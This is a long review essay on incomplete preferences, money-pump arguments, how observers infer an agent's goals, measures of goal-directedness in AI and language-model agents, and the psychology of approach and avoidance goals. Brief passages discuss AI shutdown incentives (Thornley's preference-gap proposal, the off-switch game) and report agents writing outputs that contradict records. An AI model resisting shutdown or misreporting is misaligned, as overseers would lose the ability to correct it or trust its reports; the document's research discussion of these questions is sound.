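The best-known objection to incomplete preferences is that they let people make themselves worse off. Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend all the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. In the simplest money pump, someone prefers B to C, C to A, and A to B. They trade A for C and C for B, then pay a small sum to trade B for A, so they end up with A again but less money.

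Gaps produce a different sequence. Suppose the person works at the newspaper, with scores of 7 and 4:

1. The library offers them a job that scores 4 and 7. They have no preference between the two, so they may take it.
2. The newspaper then offers them their old job back on worse terms, with scores of 6 and 3. This is more interesting than the library but leaves less free time. They again have no preference, so they may take it.

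Neither step went against their preferences, yet they have ended up with a job worse in both respects than the one they had. They could lose much more. From the newspaper, they could move to a job that scores 0 and 8, and then to one that scores 0.5 and 0.5, which is worse than the job they originally hated.

Bewley's rule blocks these sequences because each move has to raise both scores, so no series of moves can lower either. But someone who applies the rule one offer at a time, without looking further ahead, would also refuse the library if taking it were the only way to reach a job that scored 9 and 9.

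A second weakness of the objection is that the person may make each trade but doesn't have to. Someone with cyclic preferences prefers each trade to keeping what they have, whereas someone with gaps in their preferences could have stayed at the library. Gustafsson therefore adds further principles to strengthen the argument. One of them is, roughly, that agents should avoid a situation where they have nothing to gain and might later make themselves worse off. This seems too cautious for someone who can refuse the bad trade when it comes.

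### Remembering what you turned down

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) responds to the common claim among AI safety researchers that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Thornley points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. For example, the money-pump argument for completeness assumes that the agent won't follow a policy of rejecting any option worse than one it has already turned down.

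Under this policy, the person may move from the newspaper to the library, but they will then refuse the worse newspaper job because they gave up a better version of it. Refusing is consistent with their preferences, since they never preferred the worse newspaper job to the library.

One reply is that what you gave up in the past shouldn't affect what it is rational to do now. Gustafsson has a chapter against "resolute choice", sticking to an earlier plan even when you would now prefer to depart from it. The objection is serious for someone who escapes a cyclic pump by willpower, because they have to refuse a trade they want. It is weaker against Thornley's policy, because the person at the library doesn't prefer the worse newspaper job to the one they have and so can refuse it without acting against any preference.

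Another reply is that the policy amounts to complete preferences. Once the person has left the newspaper for the library, they act as though the library were better than the worse newspaper job. But someone who started at the library and never turned down the better newspaper job may still take the worse one. No fixed ranking of the three jobs explains why these two people may treat the same offer differently. A defender of completeness could include history in the outcomes, counting "the worse newspaper job after giving up the better one" as a separate outcome, but completeness would then rule out much less behaviour.

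### Gambles and plans

The dispute is still open in 2026, and part of it now concerns choices under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains the newspaper offer and which contains the library offer. You can see that the left envelope has a bonus attached, which adds 1 to both scores of whichever offer is inside.

On average, the left envelope scores 6.5 for interest and 6.5 for free time, and the right envelope scores 5.5 for each. By the rule that Dubra and colleagues use, you should prefer the left envelope. But whichever way the coin fell, the job in the right envelope isn't worse than the one in the left. If the left envelope contains the newspaper job with the bonus, which scores 8 and 5, the right contains the library job, which scores 4 and 7. If the jobs are the other way round, the left scores 5 and 8 and the right scores 7 and 4.

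According to the "Never Worse Principle", you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than another. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it follows this principle. That would expose the agent to a money pump that, according to the paper, is more serious than the one for completeness. The rule based on averages keeps transitivity but violates the principle, since it disprefers the right envelope. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) addresses a similar puzzle. Stochastic dominance is the idea that one gamble is better than another if it offers at least as good a chance of meeting every standard, and a better chance of meeting some. It is much less clear how to apply this idea when some outcomes have no ranking.

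Thornley has suggested that preference gaps could be useful in artificial agents, because an agent with no preference between shutting down sooner and later would have no reason to use resources to prevent either. This proposal would be in doubt if agents had good reason to fill such gaps.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences often have reason to complete them, because agents who accept only changes that are better by every standard miss opportunities. Suppose your job scores 5 for interest and 5 for free time, and a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether you are offered a job that scores 9 and 4 or one that scores 4 and 9. Under Bewley's rule, you would refuse either offer, because each is worse than your current job in one respect. If you planned today to accept whichever offer came, you would average 6.5 for both interest and free time.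 You should therefore prefer the plan, even though carrying it out will mean giving up some interest for more free time, or the reverse.

This is a good argument for choosing between whole plans instead of judging each offer as it comes, but planning doesn't settle every choice. Suppose you get the offer of 9 and 4 if the coin lands heads, and no offer if it lands tails. Planning to accept would average 7 for interest and 4.5 for free time, against 5 and 5 for refusing, so you would still have no preference.

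## Can an observer tell what an agent's goal is, or whether it has one?

The person with two job offers knows how they score each job for interest and free time, but an observer sees only their behaviour. If they toss a coin and take the library job, the observer may wrongly conclude that they care more about free time. A more basic difficulty is that an observer can find a goal behind any behaviour.

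### A goal for everything

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), explains how. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be a possible next action. Then define a utility function by looking at what the agent would do:

- U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h
- U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other course of action would score less, so the agent perfectly maximises U. (If a different action could make the series of steps longer, the agent might collect more points that way. Awarding no points after the first departure fixes this.)

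For the sad person, U gives one point each for phoning the friend, going for the run and rearranging the bedroom. If they had painted the fence instead, a different function would have fitted just as well. Grace (2021) points out that even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches. Even a money pump doesn't prove that someone lacks a utility function. AI Impacts, the group that published Grace's post, notes that an airline that flies you out and back takes your money and leaves you where you started, but you aren't worried, because you wanted the trip. Likewise, an observer can always say that someone with cyclic preferences enjoys trading in circles.

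Shah was answering the argument that a very intelligent machine must pursue goals, since otherwise others could exploit it. That argument shows at most that we can describe the machine as maximising some utility function, and we can describe anything that way. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right but that the issue was more complex. Grace replied that pressure towards coherence could make some behaviours more likely even if it rules none out. Grace may well be right, but showing which behaviours become more likely requires further assumptions about what the machine cares about.

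Shah's result also bears on the commenter's claim that whoever acts on purpose has a goal. If every utility function counts as a goal, the claim is true, but sneezes and falling stones have goals too. If only some functions count, the claim is informative but may be false. U is also an odd goal, because the agent cannot fail to maximise it. The sad person can fail to stop being sad, so even an ungoal is more like a goal than U is.

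### Goals that help us predict

Daniel Dennett proposed asking whether attributing a goal to something helps us predict what it will do. We can predict behaviour from physics, from what a thing was designed for, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance. If you assume that a chess grandmaster wants to win, you can predict that you will lose to them, even though you can't predict their moves. U doesn't help us predict behaviour, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent will do.

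Knowing what the sad person wants lets you predict that they will keep trying things until the sadness lifts, but not what they will try.

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), taking the intentional stance implies nothing about what a system is really like. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if attributing agency to a system is useful, that is at least good evidence that the system is an agent. But we have to check that the attribution is useful, because people readily see goals in simple moving shapes. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) cites Dennett's (1991) condition that the stance must track real patterns in the behaviour. It gives the example of lawyers who assumed that an AI system that "knew" legal citations would not make any up. The system did make some up, so their view of what it was doing had failed to predict its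 behaviour.

Another way to exclude U is to prefer short explanations. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but suggests that what matters is whether maximising utility best explains the behaviour. Suppose a mouse crosses a maze of 16 by 16 squares, with only one shortest route between any two squares. Recording 20 moves, each in one of four directions, takes 40 bits. Naming one of the 256 squares as the mouse's goal takes 8 bits, and if the mouse always takes the shortest route, this determines all 20 moves. If the mouse wanders about, neither naming a square nor writing out U move by move saves any bits.

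However, a short explanation need not mention a goal. For example, "It turns left at every step" describes a mouse running in circles and is even shorter.

In "AGI Safety from First Principles" (2020), Ngo suggested that an agent's goals must be built from the agent's own concepts, whether these refer to outcomes, rules or its own thoughts. The sad person has the concept of sadness, so "not sad" could be their goal, whereas nobody has U in mind. This seems close to what people ordinarily mean by a goal, but an observer would find the test hard to apply because people with different concepts can behave the same way.

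Researchers on AI alignment have mostly wanted a definition of goal-directedness to meet five requirements:

1. It doesn't count every utility function as a goal.
2. The more goal-directed a system is, the more we gain by explaining it through a goal instead of its mechanism.
3. More goal-directed systems adapt better when their surroundings change.
4. They take account of consequences further in the future.
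5. They have at least some ability to reach their goals, and they reach them more efficiently.

The fourth requirement reflects a worry about machines that make long-term plans, and it would be strange to demand it of someone reaching for a glass of water. The fifth counts unfairly against the sad person, who is inefficient because they don't know what would help, not because they care too little.

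Psychologists have long used the third to tell goals from habits. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets. In a later test where pressing produced no pellets, these rats pressed less than rats that had been made ill at other times. This suggests that they had been pressing to get the pellets. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after being made ill in the same way. An observer who had watched only the training would have seen the rats with shorter and longer training do the same thing.

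### Putting a number on it

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. It described a system either as a device, by listing what it does in response to each input, or as an agent, by specifying what it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. Suppose we start out thinking the two kinds equally likely, and the observed path has a probability of 1 in 50 under the agent descriptions and 1 in 1,000 under the device descriptions. The odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of an agent, a probability of about 95%. In a simple grid world, the method classified a system that ran in circles as a device and one that headed straight for a particular area as an agent.

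MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It works like this:

1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise.
2. Imagine agents that pursue it with different degrees of reliability but are otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the imaginary agent that best predicts what the real one does.
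4. Measure how much better it predicts than the assumption that every action is equally likely.

If a mouse chooses between left and right and the cheese is on the left, it scores 1 bit if it always goes left, about 0.53 bits if it goes left nine times in ten, and zero if it goes left half the time.

Their tests are also relevant to the complaint that an ungoal is too broad. An agent following the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal region in a grid was a single square, but only 18.9 when the region was four squares long. A broad goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

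But when the researchers had the method infer the utility function, the scores were 34.3 and 35.4, so the breadth of the goal made almost no difference. The agent with the larger region kept heading for the same part of it. A narrower goal therefore fitted its behaviour just as well, and counted as stronger evidence because fewer policies do well by a narrower goal. An observer using this method could easily credit an agent with a more definite goal than it has, much as someone who sees a person take the first acceptable flat might conclude that they had wanted that flat all along.

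Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure can't separate a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that their score is always zero for a goal that the agent's actions can't affect. This prevents the measure from finding cheese-seeking everywhere, but it also wrongly gives a score of zero to a mouse that is looking for cheese. Taylor made the same objection to the cyberneticists with his example of someone groping in the dark for matches that aren't there.

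Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specifically we should describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food, and it may want it now or later. They add that when two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become impractical. They conclude that a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system.

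The question of how finely to describe a goal seems less damaging than they suggest. We can often answer it by changing the situation, such as by replacing the cheese with bread. If two descriptions of the goal predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, it isn't obvious that the measure has missed anything by not separating them. Their argument is stronger against a single score from a single maze.

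Looking inside an agent may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can pursue the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognisable mark. But weights are hard to interpret, and sorting points into two groups is barely a goal.

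Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success using a network's activity while it worked. They told a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. On 7-by-7 grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on 15-by-15 grids. They then used the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of where it represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

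This suggests that the model often went wrong because its map was imprecise, not because it had stopped pursuing the goal. Some of the matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves. The researchers couldn't reliably change the model's behaviour by altering this activity, so they haven't shown that it uses the map.

In another test, the researchers placed a useless key in the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It is hard to tell whether the key was a second goal for the model or a distraction from its only goal.

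Other researchers look for goals that last. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari on which a purely reactive system scores 0, one that can restate a goal but is easily redirected scores 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context scores 2. Such a scale has to distinguish being easily redirected from changing for a good reason. Otherwise, the villagers who stopped burning down houses to get roast pork would score lower for having stopped.

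### Different goals, the same behaviour

Even when we know that an agent has a goal, it can be hard to tell what the goal is. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares four methods of inferring an agent's goal from its path. The best method was right 14% of the time when given a tenth of the path, and 56% of the time when given all of it.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied a general version of this problem in "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000). A reward function gives each state a number of points, and the agent tries to collect as many as possible, with later points counting for less. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the rewards. Let r be the list of rewards and γ, which is less than 1, the rate at which later points lose value. P contains the chances of moving from each state to each other state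 if the agent carries on as it does, and Pₐ contains those chances if it takes action a instead. The observed behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP)⁻¹ r is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from each state. The condition means the agent could never do better by taking a different action once and then carrying on as before. If every state has the same reward, every state also has the same expected total, so changing actions makes no difference. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour, including that of someone who doesn't care what happens. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives, but this rule only chooses among rewards that all fit.

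Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how an agent should act either, so wanting to avoid something can look the same as wanting its opposite. Suppose part of a game takes place in a swamp. One player loses a point for every minute in the swamp and gets nothing elsewhere. Another gets nothing in the swamp and a point for every minute elsewhere. We might say the first wants to be out of the swamp and the second wants to be on dry land. But the second player's rewards are just the first player's with one added, so if the game never ends, both should make the same moves. An observer could tell them apart only if they were allowed to quit. For the first player, quitting is as good as finding a way out, whereas the second would rather find a way out and keep playing.

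People also make mistakes, which makes the problem harder. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we can explain the same behaviour by a reward and perfect rationality, by the opposite reward and perfect irrationality, or by no reward and a fixed way of acting.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't identify someone's goals just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. A full description of someone's goals and mistakes determines what they will do. If we add "and they get a point for doing it", that description becomes Shah's function U and is hardly any longer. So preferring short explanations rules out a U written move by move, but it can't rule out one described this briefly. They concluded that an observer also needs assumptions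 about what counts as a mistake.

An agent's beliefs are similarly hard to infer from its behaviour unless we know its goals. We can usually guess what a dog believes from what it does, because we know roughly what dogs want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, so many combinations of the two could explain the same behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents whose utility we already know. If such an agent keeps making the best choice however we change its surroundings, then in almost all cases we can work out from its choices how it represents the causes and effects that matter to that utility.

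Changing an agent's surroundings can also reveal its goal. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result that an observer who can design new situations can in principle identify an agent's goal. But the result assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, always does what is best for its goal, and keeps the same goal in every new situation. The method would not work for the sad person, who doesn't know what is best for their goal.

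### Helping someone whose goal you don't know

A helper can start acting before it knows the goal. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game in which a person and a robot both score points according to what the person wants. The person knows what that is, but the robot has only a probability for each possibility. The robot can learn by watching the person, and the person has a reason to act in ways that show what they want. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

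Suppose that a friend is thinking of buying concert tickets for someone. The friend thinks there is a 60% chance that the concert would be worth 10 to that person and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10:

- Buying the tickets without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking first, and buying only if the answer is yes, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If U is the unknown value of the concert and E stands for an average, the general rule is

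E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so asking is never worse if it costs nothing and the other person answers correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this in 2017 to argue that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off.

The argument depends on the sad person knowing whether a concert would help. If they have no idea and say yes or no at random, asking is worth only 1 on average, less than just buying the tickets. Lawrence Chan and colleagues relaxed this assumption in "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" (2019). In their version, the person learns how good each option is by trying it, while the robot sees the choices but not the results. They found that people who do better alone don't always do better with help, because the robot learns most from choices that reveal what the person has experienced.

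That model would suit the sad person quite well. It still assumes that each option has a fixed value to be discovered. But if someone would come to love whichever subject they studied, the helper would partly determine what that person ended up wanting by choosing the course.

### Language models with nothing to do

Several recent experiments have left AI agents without a stated task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six language models they could do what they wanted, and gave them a way to message a human operator. Each model had three runs of ten cycles and kept its notes from one cycle to the next. The agents carried out projects in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on themselves in four, and philosophised about their own nature in seven. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 led to projects, and all three with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led to philosophy.

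One o3 agent set out to build a knowledge base and began with ant colonies. A few cycles later it thought of an algorithm in which artificial ants leave scents that repel as well as attract. It then wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the code. The algorithm looks like the kind of goal Dewey described, one that arises in the middle of an activity.

It is less clear that the agents started without a goal. Their instructions described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. The o3 agent's first objective, to build a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", repeats that description almost word for word. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from the models' training on human writing.

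In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models "free time". When the models could only write, they produced very similar work, and another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". When they had a computer and web access, their activities differed more. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models also did more in each session.

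The researchers then had the models choose between pairs of tasks and start on the one they chose. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. More capable models were less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, although this trend was weaker when the researchers excluded models that often chose an option because of its position on the page.

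These preferences are selection criteria. They help us predict which task a model will choose, but not what would satisfy it. Someone who would rather write crossword clues than convert numerals need not have the goal of writing crossword clues.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten models, several of them small, into simulated public offices. Each office was a set of files, such as a hospital's staffing plans or a city's budget proposals, and contained problems to find, including pending reviews and gaps in the records. An agent could take up to 50 turns. In 1,800 runs, its instructions were no more specific than "Do what you want" or "You have no assigned task". In another 600, it had to write a summary of the files:

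| | No definite task | Told to write a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read the office's records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Produced a document or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

In 80% of the runs without a definite task, the agent wrote nothing and carried on until it ran out of turns or time, often rereading files. An observer would have trouble saying that its goal was to read the files, because it should then have stopped when it had read them. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved more like an agent with a goal in the narrow sense. It typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped.

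The researchers also tried the instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", which asks the agent to find a problem without saying what would solve it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the problems in 87% of its runs, though in 35% it wrote something that contradicted the records. The nine other models mentioned at least one problem in 59% of their runs but worked on one in only 3%. In about a third of runs they wrote that they needed an instruction, but the researchers had given them no way to ask for one.

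## Do people do better with a positive goal, a negative goal or none?

Even if "not this" counts as a goal, it might be a bad one to act on. The commenter who supported the objector under Alicorn's post argued that trying to escape something sets off stress responses that evolved for short emergencies, so people who want to keep up an effort for months need something good to seek. The commenter also thought that rewording a problem as a goal doesn't always help, because what matters is the person's attitude.

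The second claim makes the first harder to test. Psychologists usually sort goals by their wording, so "get fit" is an approach goal and "stop eating sweets" is an avoidance goal. If the commenter is right, a goal's wording doesn't reliably show the attitude behind it.

### A year of resolutions

*A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,066 people in Sweden through 2017. Participants wrote their resolutions in their own words, and the researchers classified about two thirds of participants' first resolutions as approach goals. Among those who answered the final questionnaire, 58.9% of people with approach goals counted as successful, compared with 47.1% of people with avoidance goals.

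People chose their own resolutions, so this gap is only a correlation. The things people resolve to stop doing, such as smoking, may be harder to change than the things they resolve to start. Participants also rated their own success, and nobody checked. They counted as successful if they gave themselves at least 70% on a scale from having abandoned the resolution to keeping it fully. It is easier to be generous when rating a vow to take better care of yourself than a vow to give up cigarettes, because you know whether you have smoked one. If approach goals are more often vague in this way, generous ratings may explain some of the gap.

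What the researchers did assign at random was support:

| Group | Support | Average self-rating over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three follow-ups | 55.9% |
| 2 | Monthly follow-ups, a named supporter and one email of advice and exercises | 62.3% |
| 3 | As group 2, plus three more emails and instructions on how to set goals | 52.5% |

People in the third group were told to aim at approaching something instead of avoiding it, yet they did worse than the second group and no better than the first. The approach wording may not be to blame, since they were also told to make their goals specific and set six interim goals. Oscarsson and colleagues suggest that a specific goal makes failure easier to notice. Someone who has promised to exercise twice a week knows when they have missed a session, whereas someone who has promised to look after their health can be pleased with any improvement. Still,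 if rewording a goal helped a lot, we would expect the third group to have done better.

### Avoidance and well-being

The psychologist Andrew Elliot, whose definition of a goal includes the words "approach or avoid", has spent much of his career studying the difference between the two. In *Avoidance motivation is resource depleting* (2013), Elliot, Schüler and colleagues explain why avoidance might be hard to sustain. An avoidance goal gives people something to stay away from but nothing to move towards, so it offers little guidance or sense of progress. It also keeps their attention on a threat, which makes them worry, and the best they can feel if they succeed is relief.

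They think avoidance can still help with tasks that need close attention to detail, with giving up smoking, and in the short run. This fits the commenter's remark about emergencies.

Oertig and colleagues gave 283 students in Switzerland pairs of statements with much the same content, such as "I really do not want to neglect my hobby activities" (the avoidance version) and "I really would like to have regular time for my hobby activities". The students picked whichever version matched their own goal, or neither. Those who picked more avoidance versions reported a slightly larger fall in energy, concentration and self-discipline over the next month. In a second study, of 132 students nearing the end of term, the relationship was stronger, and well-being fell too.

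Pairing the statements keeps the subject of the goal constant, but the students still chose between them. A student who is already anxious may prefer the negative version and also have a worse month. Measuring everyone twice partly addresses this, since the researchers could look at changes as well as levels, but anxiety could still have caused both the choice and the decline.

Mood seems to be related to the kinds of goals people have. In *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression*, depressed people listed fewer approach goals than a comparison group (an average of 5.2 versus 7.2) and more avoidance goals (4.9 versus 4.2). *Spontaneous Goal-Related Cognition Predicts Well-Being and Real-World Goal Attainment Across Adulthood* (2026) also links depression to having fewer approach goals, and anxiety to having more avoidance goals. So sadness could be part of the reason the sad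 person has nothing positive to aim for.

In *A longitudinal analysis of self-regulation and well-being*, Elliot, Thrash and Murayama (2011) studied how avoidance goals might do harm. In two studies that followed people over time, those with more avoidance goals later experienced more stressful events, which partly accounted for their falling well-being. The second study suggested that these people also tended to cope with difficulties by avoiding them, which may have let the difficulties grow. The results held after the researchers controlled for basic personality traits, so personality is less likely to explain everything. But the researchers did not assign the goals, so other causes remain possible.

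The pattern also varies between countries. *A cross cultural analysis of avoidance relative to approach personal goals* (2001) found that people with more avoidance goals had lower well-being in the United States but not in South Korea or Russia, where avoidance goals were more common. This counts against explaining the pattern by the structure of avoidance goals, since they lack a destination in every country. Elliot, Sedikides and colleagues later found in *Cross-cultural generality and specificity in self-regulation* (2012) that avoidance goals predicted lower well-being in both the United States and Japan. People with more avoidance goals did worse on measures of living a meaningful life in both countries, but the other losses were in relationships with others in Japan and in how people felt as individuals in the United States. Earlier researchers may therefore have measured the wrong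 part of well-being, though measuring several parts also makes it easier to find some relationship.

The proposed mechanism is the weakest part of this research. Elliot's 2013 chapter and the commenter both rely on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited store of mental energy. The main support for the theory came from experiments in which people who exerted self-control on one task did worse on the next. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had repeated a version of this experiment with more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect. Avoidance may still be tiring, but probably for some other reason.

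### When the experimenter chooses the goal

Researchers have to assign people avoidance goals to find out whether avoidance itself makes them do worse. In an experiment by Roskes and colleagues, which Elliot's chapter describes, 78 Dutch students did arithmetic problems. On some problems they could only win a point, by answering correctly, and on the others they could only lose one, by answering wrongly. Half the students had 18 seconds for each problem and half had 8.

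The two scoring rules differ by a constant, as the two players' rewards do in the swamp, so anyone who cared only about their total should have tried equally hard under both. Overall, the students did equally well under both. The shorter time limit clearly hurt their performance when they were trying not to lose points, but had no significant effect when they were trying to win them. So trying to avoid losses seems to have made a difference only when conditions were already difficult.

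There have been many such experiments, mostly on people trying to do well at some task. Noordzij, Giel and van Mierlo (2021), in *A meta-analysis of induced achievement goals*, combined 90 of them, with 11,247 participants. The experimenters had tried to give people one of four aims, or none:

- to master the task
- to avoid falling short of mastering it
- to do better than other people, or show them how able one is
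- to avoid doing worse than other people, or looking incompetent

The differences in performance below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means people with the first aim did better. A difference of 0.35, for example, means the average person in the first group did better than about 64% of the second group.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
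| Master the task / avoid falling short | 3 | 0.35 | −0.06 to 0.75 |
| Beat others / avoid doing worse | 18 | 0.17 | −0.21 to 0.56 |
| Master the task / no goal | 27 | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.42 |
| Beat others / no goal | 30 | −0.08 | −0.29 to 0.13 |
| Avoid falling short / no goal | 2 | 0.21 | −0.27 to 0.68 |
| Avoid doing worse / no goal | 8 | 0.15 | −0.14 to 0.44 |

The first two rows compare aims that differ only in being positive or negative. Both estimates favour the positive aim, but both intervals include zero. An earlier review that pooled the two positive aims and compared them with the two negative ones did find better performance with positive aims, so there may be a small advantage that the separate comparisons are too imprecise to detect. The last two rows show no sign that a negative aim is worse than none. Only the aim of mastering the task reliably beat having no assigned goal.

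But the commenter was talking about sustained effort, and the results for motivation are more favourable to that claim. People trying to beat others reported motivation 0.42 standard deviations higher than people trying not to do worse than others. When participants were free to stop, those trying to master the task kept going 0.69 standard deviations longer than those trying not to do worse than others. But each result comes from only four effect sizes, and the second comparison varies both whether the goal is positive or negative and whether it concerns the task or other people. Persisting with an experimental task is also very different from getting out of debt.

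Correlational studies show a clearer pattern than the experiments, though it may be misleading. *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Reported Achievement Goals and Nonself-Report Performance* (2014) covered 98 papers and 33,983 people. People who reported approach goals tended to perform better, and those who reported avoidance goals tended to perform worse. One likely reason the experiments differ is that, outside them, people who expect to do badly adopt avoidance goals, such as not coming last.

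*Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* (2016) reports an experiment in which students at the University of Rochester worked on puzzles under a restriction, described to some as something they "must do" and to others as something they "must not do". The paper concludes that the negative wording did harm because it made people feel that someone was limiting their freedom. If so, rewording a goal can help when it comes from someone else. It is less clear why it would help the sad person, who isn't under anybody's orders.

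### "Do your best"

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades comparing specific, difficult goals with the instruction to "do your best". In a 1975 study by Latham and James Baldes, drivers who were doing their best loaded logging trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. After their managers set a goal of 94%, the average load rose above 90% within months. That study had no comparison group, but many later experiments did. Locke and Latham reported in 2002 that meta-analyses had found an advantage of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations for specific, difficult goals.

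Their explanation is that "do your best" lets each person decide what is good enough. In Simon's terms, the driver sets their own aspiration level, and may set it low. A specific goal also makes it easier for people to judge their own progress, which, according to *The effect of self-efficacy and self-set grade goals on academic outcomes* (2024), increases motivation.

The drivers already knew how to load a truck, but the US Air Force recruits studied by Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman (1989) were still learning their task, a simulation of air traffic control. Giving them a specific target score early in training made them do worse. Locke and Latham came to recommend that people new to a complex task aim instead to learn something specific about how to do it. For example, someone taking up exercise might aim to find three kinds they enjoy rather than to walk 10,000 steps a day.

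Swann, Buchan and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, argue that health professionals have largely missed this change and still give inactive people specific targets. They cite a meta-analysis in which setting goals increased physical activity by about 0.55 standard deviations, and the goals didn't have to be specific to work. They think almost any goal is likely to get people moving more than having no goal would.

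One alternative is an open goal, such as "see how far you can walk in 6 minutes". According to *Easy or difficult?* (2026), people in some groups are more interested in repeating an activity after an open goal than after a SMART goal (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). The advantage seems greatest for people who aren't yet active, while Swann and colleagues say specific targets may suit people who already exercise a lot.

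A walker with an open goal can avoid failure because they have no set distance to reach. The goal still gives them a selection criterion, since walking faster gets them further, but they stop when the time runs out. Novelty search was similar in that the experimenters ended the run. Open goals are therefore evidence that a goal can motivate people without specifying the result that would satisfy them.

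People with no goal at all are harder to study. In *Comparing 3 Goal-Setting Techniques to Promote Adherence to National Physical Activity Guidelines*, Joseph, Pituch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 inactive adults to four groups. One had a weekly target of 150 minutes of exercise, one chose its own targets, and one had to do 20% more each week than the week before. Coaches encouraged the fourth group to exercise more but never mentioned a target. Everyone also received an activity tracker and help with planning. With so few people, the trial could only show that a larger one was practical, and 21 of the 24 stayed to the end. Joseph and colleagues point out that members of the fourth group may have set their own goals. The same could be true of any "no goal" group, including those in the meta-analysis of achievement goals.

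### "Find whatever you can"

A specific goal sometimes gets in the way of learning, as John Sweller and Marvin Levine showed with mazes in 1982. *Emotional Well-Being, Cognitive Load and Academic Attainment* reports that people in their study who knew where the goal was failed to learn the maze's structure, and so sometimes couldn't solve even fairly simple problems. Knowing the goal's position tempts people to keep heading towards it, even when the way out starts in the opposite direction. Lehman and Stanley's robots got stuck in dead ends for a similar reason.

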